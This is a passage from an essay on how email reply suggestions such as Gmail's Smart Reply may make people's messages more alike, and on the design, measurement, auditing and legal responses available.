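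That exercise tests whether one response suits a varied group of people. A designer of suggested replies must also consider the combined effect of 1,000 copies of that response. "Sounds good!" may be the best single reply for nearly everyone, but offering different people different replies may still be the best policy.

Anthropic warns that Claude could have "an outsized effect on society" by nudging many people toward its own views, and it wants to avoid "a homogenization of views". This concern is about what people think rather than how they word their messages. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what someone requests. By that principle, a suggested reply that appears under every email needs a stronger justification than a draft the user asked for. But Anthropic also says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, which is a reason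 not to simply remove suggestions.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, introduces a version organised around five values, none of which is variety of expression. Two of the values could conflict here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and lists following social and professional norms as part of care. A model that closely follows the norms of business email will tend to write what everyone else writes.

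The principle closest to variety comes from an earlier version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes that version, endorses intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". That principle limits what a model may refuse to do, so a model could follow it completely and still begin every email the same way. The same version also set a default conversational style, "warm, empathetic, and helpful", for everyone who didn't ask for another. The October update removed most of the detailed style guidance, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

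Anthropic and OpenAI differ on whether the model or the company should think about society as a whole. Anthropic wants Claude to keep its potential influence in mind. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The difference matters little for suggested replies, because a model answering one email has no access to what it has suggested to everybody else, and only the company running the service can count how often the same suggestion is made. Neither company's guidance governs Gmail, which uses Google's own models.

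### Whether to show a suggestion at all

The simplest change is to leave suggestions off until someone turns them on. People tend to keep defaults, so this could reduce use a good deal. In the earlier illustration, accepted suggestions appeared in 11% of messages when the feature was on by default and 7% when it was off by default. With the invented similarity values used earlier, the rise in mean similarity would shrink from about 0.008 to 0.005.

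Turning suggestions off by default addresses the worry about who controls people's wording, since nobody receives words they didn't ask for. It does little to keep those who do ask from writing more alike. People on Change.org had to request a draft, and their petitions still became more similar. The main drawback of this default is that some people who find writing hard will never discover the feature.

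A service could instead ask each new user once whether they want suggestions. In the organ donation experiment, 79% of people agreed to donate when they had to choose, almost as many as when donating was the default. Choosing email suggestions is a very different decision, but the result suggests that asking may not reduce uptake much. The question would have to cover suggestions alone, unlike Gmail's current switch.

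Another possibility is to keep suggestions on but withhold them from sensitive messages. Google set a precedent in 2018, when it stopped Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns. This blocked many correct guesses along with the wrong ones, so Google was in effect judging the suggestions by their overall pattern rather than one by one.

The precedent has limits. A wrong pronoun can offend the person who reads it, so Google had a reason to act that didn't depend on scale. Pronouns also form a short list that software can block, whereas people can express grief without using any particular word.

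Smart Reply's record suggests that choosing when to offer replies is difficult. For *EnronSR*, Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) sent old emails from the energy company Enron to new Gmail accounts and recorded Google's suggestions. Smart Reply offered nothing for 64% of the emails that the original recipients had answered, and 60% of the emails it did suggest replies to had received no answer. In one case the original recipient had written "I do not want my name in the article", while Google suggested "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me."

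A detector for sensitive messages would make mistakes too, but they needn't do much harm. If 2% of messages are sensitive, and the detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, almost three quarters of the messages it flags will be ordinary, and their senders will lose a few seconds. Someone who needs help with a condolence letter would lose more, so the service should still offer help on request, starting with spelling and grammar. This arrangement suits people who value effort as a sign of care, and it gives up little of the time that suggestions save.

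### Showing different people different words

Showing different people different suggestions addresses convergence directly. When Shay and colleagues sent the same message to several Gmail accounts, the accounts generally received identical suggestions, so Gmail could have varied them much more in 2022. Choosing suggestions at random, in proportion to how often people already use each reply, would preserve the existing mix.

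Chance would then influence how people come across. If one user gets "Happy to!" and another gets "Fine" in answer to the same request, the second may seem cold through bad luck. The service could reduce this problem by choosing only among replies that raters judge equally suitable, but this would bring back some of their preference for the familiar. Random variety also wouldn't satisfy critics who object to a company choosing the list at all.

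Variety in wording also doesn't guarantee variety in tone. Google ensures that some sets include a negative reply, but software that Shay and colleagues used classed 81.2% of the suggestions as positive. The software had no neutral category, so it had to class even a plain "Will do." as positive or negative. Still, two other measures gave similar results, and people's own replies were negative about twice as often as the suggestions. Shay and colleagues add that users may want an assistant that leans positive.

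A developer can try to restore variety when a language model generates text, usually by raising the temperature, *T*. This setting raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. If training has pushed a polite opening from 60% to 90%, a temperature of about 5.4 brings it back to 60%. But the same setting makes errors far more likely. If the right word had been 1,000 times as probable as a wrong one, it would now be only 3.6 times as probable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a study in which higher temperature was only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence.

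Verbalized Sampling avoids this problem by asking the model for several responses and their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The software then picks one of the five at random, weighted by those probabilities. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists this among several methods, including one that adds random strings of characters to the request so that the model starts from a different point each time.

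Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for many answers, on questions with a range of acceptable answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the range and the version with probabilities covered 87%. When the instructions were arranged differently, the figures were 76% and 78%. Most of the variety seems to come from asking for a long list, which an email service can easily do.

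Generating many candidate replies helps only if the final choice preserves their variety. If the service generates twenty replies and shows everyone the one with the highest predicted acceptance, the other nineteen make no difference. *PRISM* (2026) cites evidence that lost variety can come from the training data and the model's learned weights, as well as from how software picks the words, so developers may also have to change the training. *Forty Shades of Blue* does this by training a model to write in several distinct modes and to switch between them when given a special marker.

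### Asking for the writer's point first

People tend to keep their own ideas when they decide what to say before they see a suggestion. *Content-Driven Local Response* describes an email app built around this order. The user taps a sentence in the incoming email and can type an answer or a few keywords, and the suggestions adapt to that text. The incoming email stays on the screen, whereas the drafting tools in Gmail and Outlook at the time covered it with a pop-up, so people had to judge a draft from their memory of the email.

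*Content-Driven Local Response* reports that, in a test with 126 people, content was more varied with its approach than with a tool that wrote the whole reply first, and people typed less than they did without help. This fits Burtch's account and should also ease Bhat and colleagues' worry about suggestions that arrive too early.

Users who are invited to type first may still skip that step. In an earlier trial of the app with 17 people, users accepted nearly 80% of their chosen suggestions without entering any text of their own, and 30% of the emails consisted entirely of unedited suggestions. The trial version offered two positive, two neutral and two negative answers to each sentence, so users did have a real choice of answer. A stricter design could wait for a few words before suggesting anything, but having to type "yes" to get "Yes, that works" would remove most of the benefit of a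 suggestion. The approach makes most sense for longer emails and requests for an opinion.

### Personalization and the pull of old habits

Users seem to like software that adapts to them. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a drafting tool that helps people describe the tone they want and saves their preferences for later emails. In a test with 16 people, its drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for drafts from an ordinary chatbot interface. One participant in an earlier interview study complained that language models always begin with "I hope this message finds you well" and never remember the greeting the participant replaces it with.

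But even if drafts get better, comparing their quality can't show whether different users' emails stay different. Smart Compose, which blends a personal model with a shared one, gives a rough idea of what to expect.

The shared part is the same for everyone, so two users' blended probabilities differ only by the difference between their personal models multiplied by α, the weight on the personal model. Accuracy was highest at an α of 0.4, which preserves two fifths of that difference. If one person ends 90% of emails with "Cheers" and another ends 10% that way, their blended probabilities are 32 points apart instead of 80. A service that valued variety would choose an α above 0.4 and accept some worse predictions.

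Menus of tones preserve less individual style. Yao and colleagues describe a tool with four switches, which allow 16 combinations, but everyone who picks the same combination still shares a style. Seven of the eight people in the interview study found preset categories too rigid.

Personalization can also hold people to their past habits. Someone who wants to stop apologising in every email will keep seeing suggested apologies, because the software learned from the old emails. Training only on recent emails helps, and Google's personal models used only the past few months. But recent emails may contain suggestions the user accepted, and the software would then learn its own phrases as the user's style. Google could train the personal model only on text that people typed themselves, but after years of heavy use, some people might have little such text left.

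Personalization may well preserve variety in greetings and sign-offs, though perhaps not in the answers, but it requires closer analysis of private mail. Users should be able to see, edit, or reset what the system has learned.

### Measuring the whole population

A company can't tell whether any of these changes work without measuring messages in aggregate. It could start by keeping suggestions off by default for a small, randomly chosen group of users for a year or more, long enough for habits to change. People who need the feature should be free to turn it on. The company can still compare the groups as it first assigned them, so that it doesn't mistake differences between people for effects of the tool.

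The obvious measures would be average sentiment and mean pairwise similarity among messages of equal length. The company should also track how often people decline requests, since suggestions might make refusals rarer without changing anyone's tone. It should report results for each language and region, because a global average can hide a large change in a small group.

Spillover complicates comparing people who have suggestions with people who don't, since those without them still receive mail from those with them. Suppose suggestions make a user's messages 0.03 warmer, and receiving warmer mail makes anyone's replies 0.02 warmer. Messages then become 0.05 warmer in the group with suggestions and 0.02 warmer in the comparison group. The measured difference is 0.03, so the test misses two fifths of the total effect.

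Assigning whole workplaces instead of individuals would reduce this error. If 80% of the mail in an office without suggestions comes from inside that office, spillover there falls to 0.004, and the measured difference rises to 0.046. The estimate would be less precise, because a service has far fewer workplaces than users and workplaces vary a good deal. To measure spillover, the company could give suggestions to half the staff in some offices and see what happens to the other half.

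Privacy limits what a company should collect, but less than one might expect. Mean pairwise similarity seems to require comparing one person's messages with another's, yet the average embedding is enough. If each embedding has length 1 and the average of all *n* embeddings has length *R*, then

mean pairwise similarity = (*n* × *R*² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Each phone could add its embeddings to an encrypted total, so the company would see only the sum. Counting phrases is harder because a service would normally protect privacy by reporting only phrases that many users share, and convergence removes the rare ones. The service could instead publish the share of messages that contain no common phrase. A drop in that share would show the loss while keeping the wording private.

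People who switch smart features off haven't agreed to let those features process their mail, so a company may need separate permission to include their data, even in an average. The objections to Facebook's emotion experiment are another reason to tell users about long-running tests.

### Outside checks and the law

A company's measurements are of limited use to the public if the company decides which ones to release. Shay and colleagues show how much outsiders can learn without access to anyone's private mail. They used the Enron emails, which became public after a legal case. They created a Gmail account to represent each of 150 employees, recreated 34,626 received messages in May 2022, and later deleted the accounts.

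An audit like this shows which replies Google suggests, but not which ones people accept. The emails were two decades old and came from one company, though the researchers judged that at most 7% of a sample of replies contained outdated language. They couldn't tell whether Google was testing different versions on different accounts. Still, other researchers could repeat the audit every year, with accounts in several countries, to track whether suggestions were becoming warmer or more alike. Companies could help by providing test accounts and publishing the kinds of wording they exclude.

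Existing law covers parts of this problem, but no major law appears to address the combined effect of individually harmless suggestions. Gmail's suggestions are off by default in Europe because of data protection rules, which concern how mail is processed. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm, but a cheerful stock reply is very unlikely to meet that test. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, but it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user wrote.

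The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating scale. It makes the largest online platforms assess the risks they pose to society and give approved researchers access to data. Private email and messaging fall outside its definition of an online platform, so researchers can't use the Act to obtain even average figures on what Gmail suggests.
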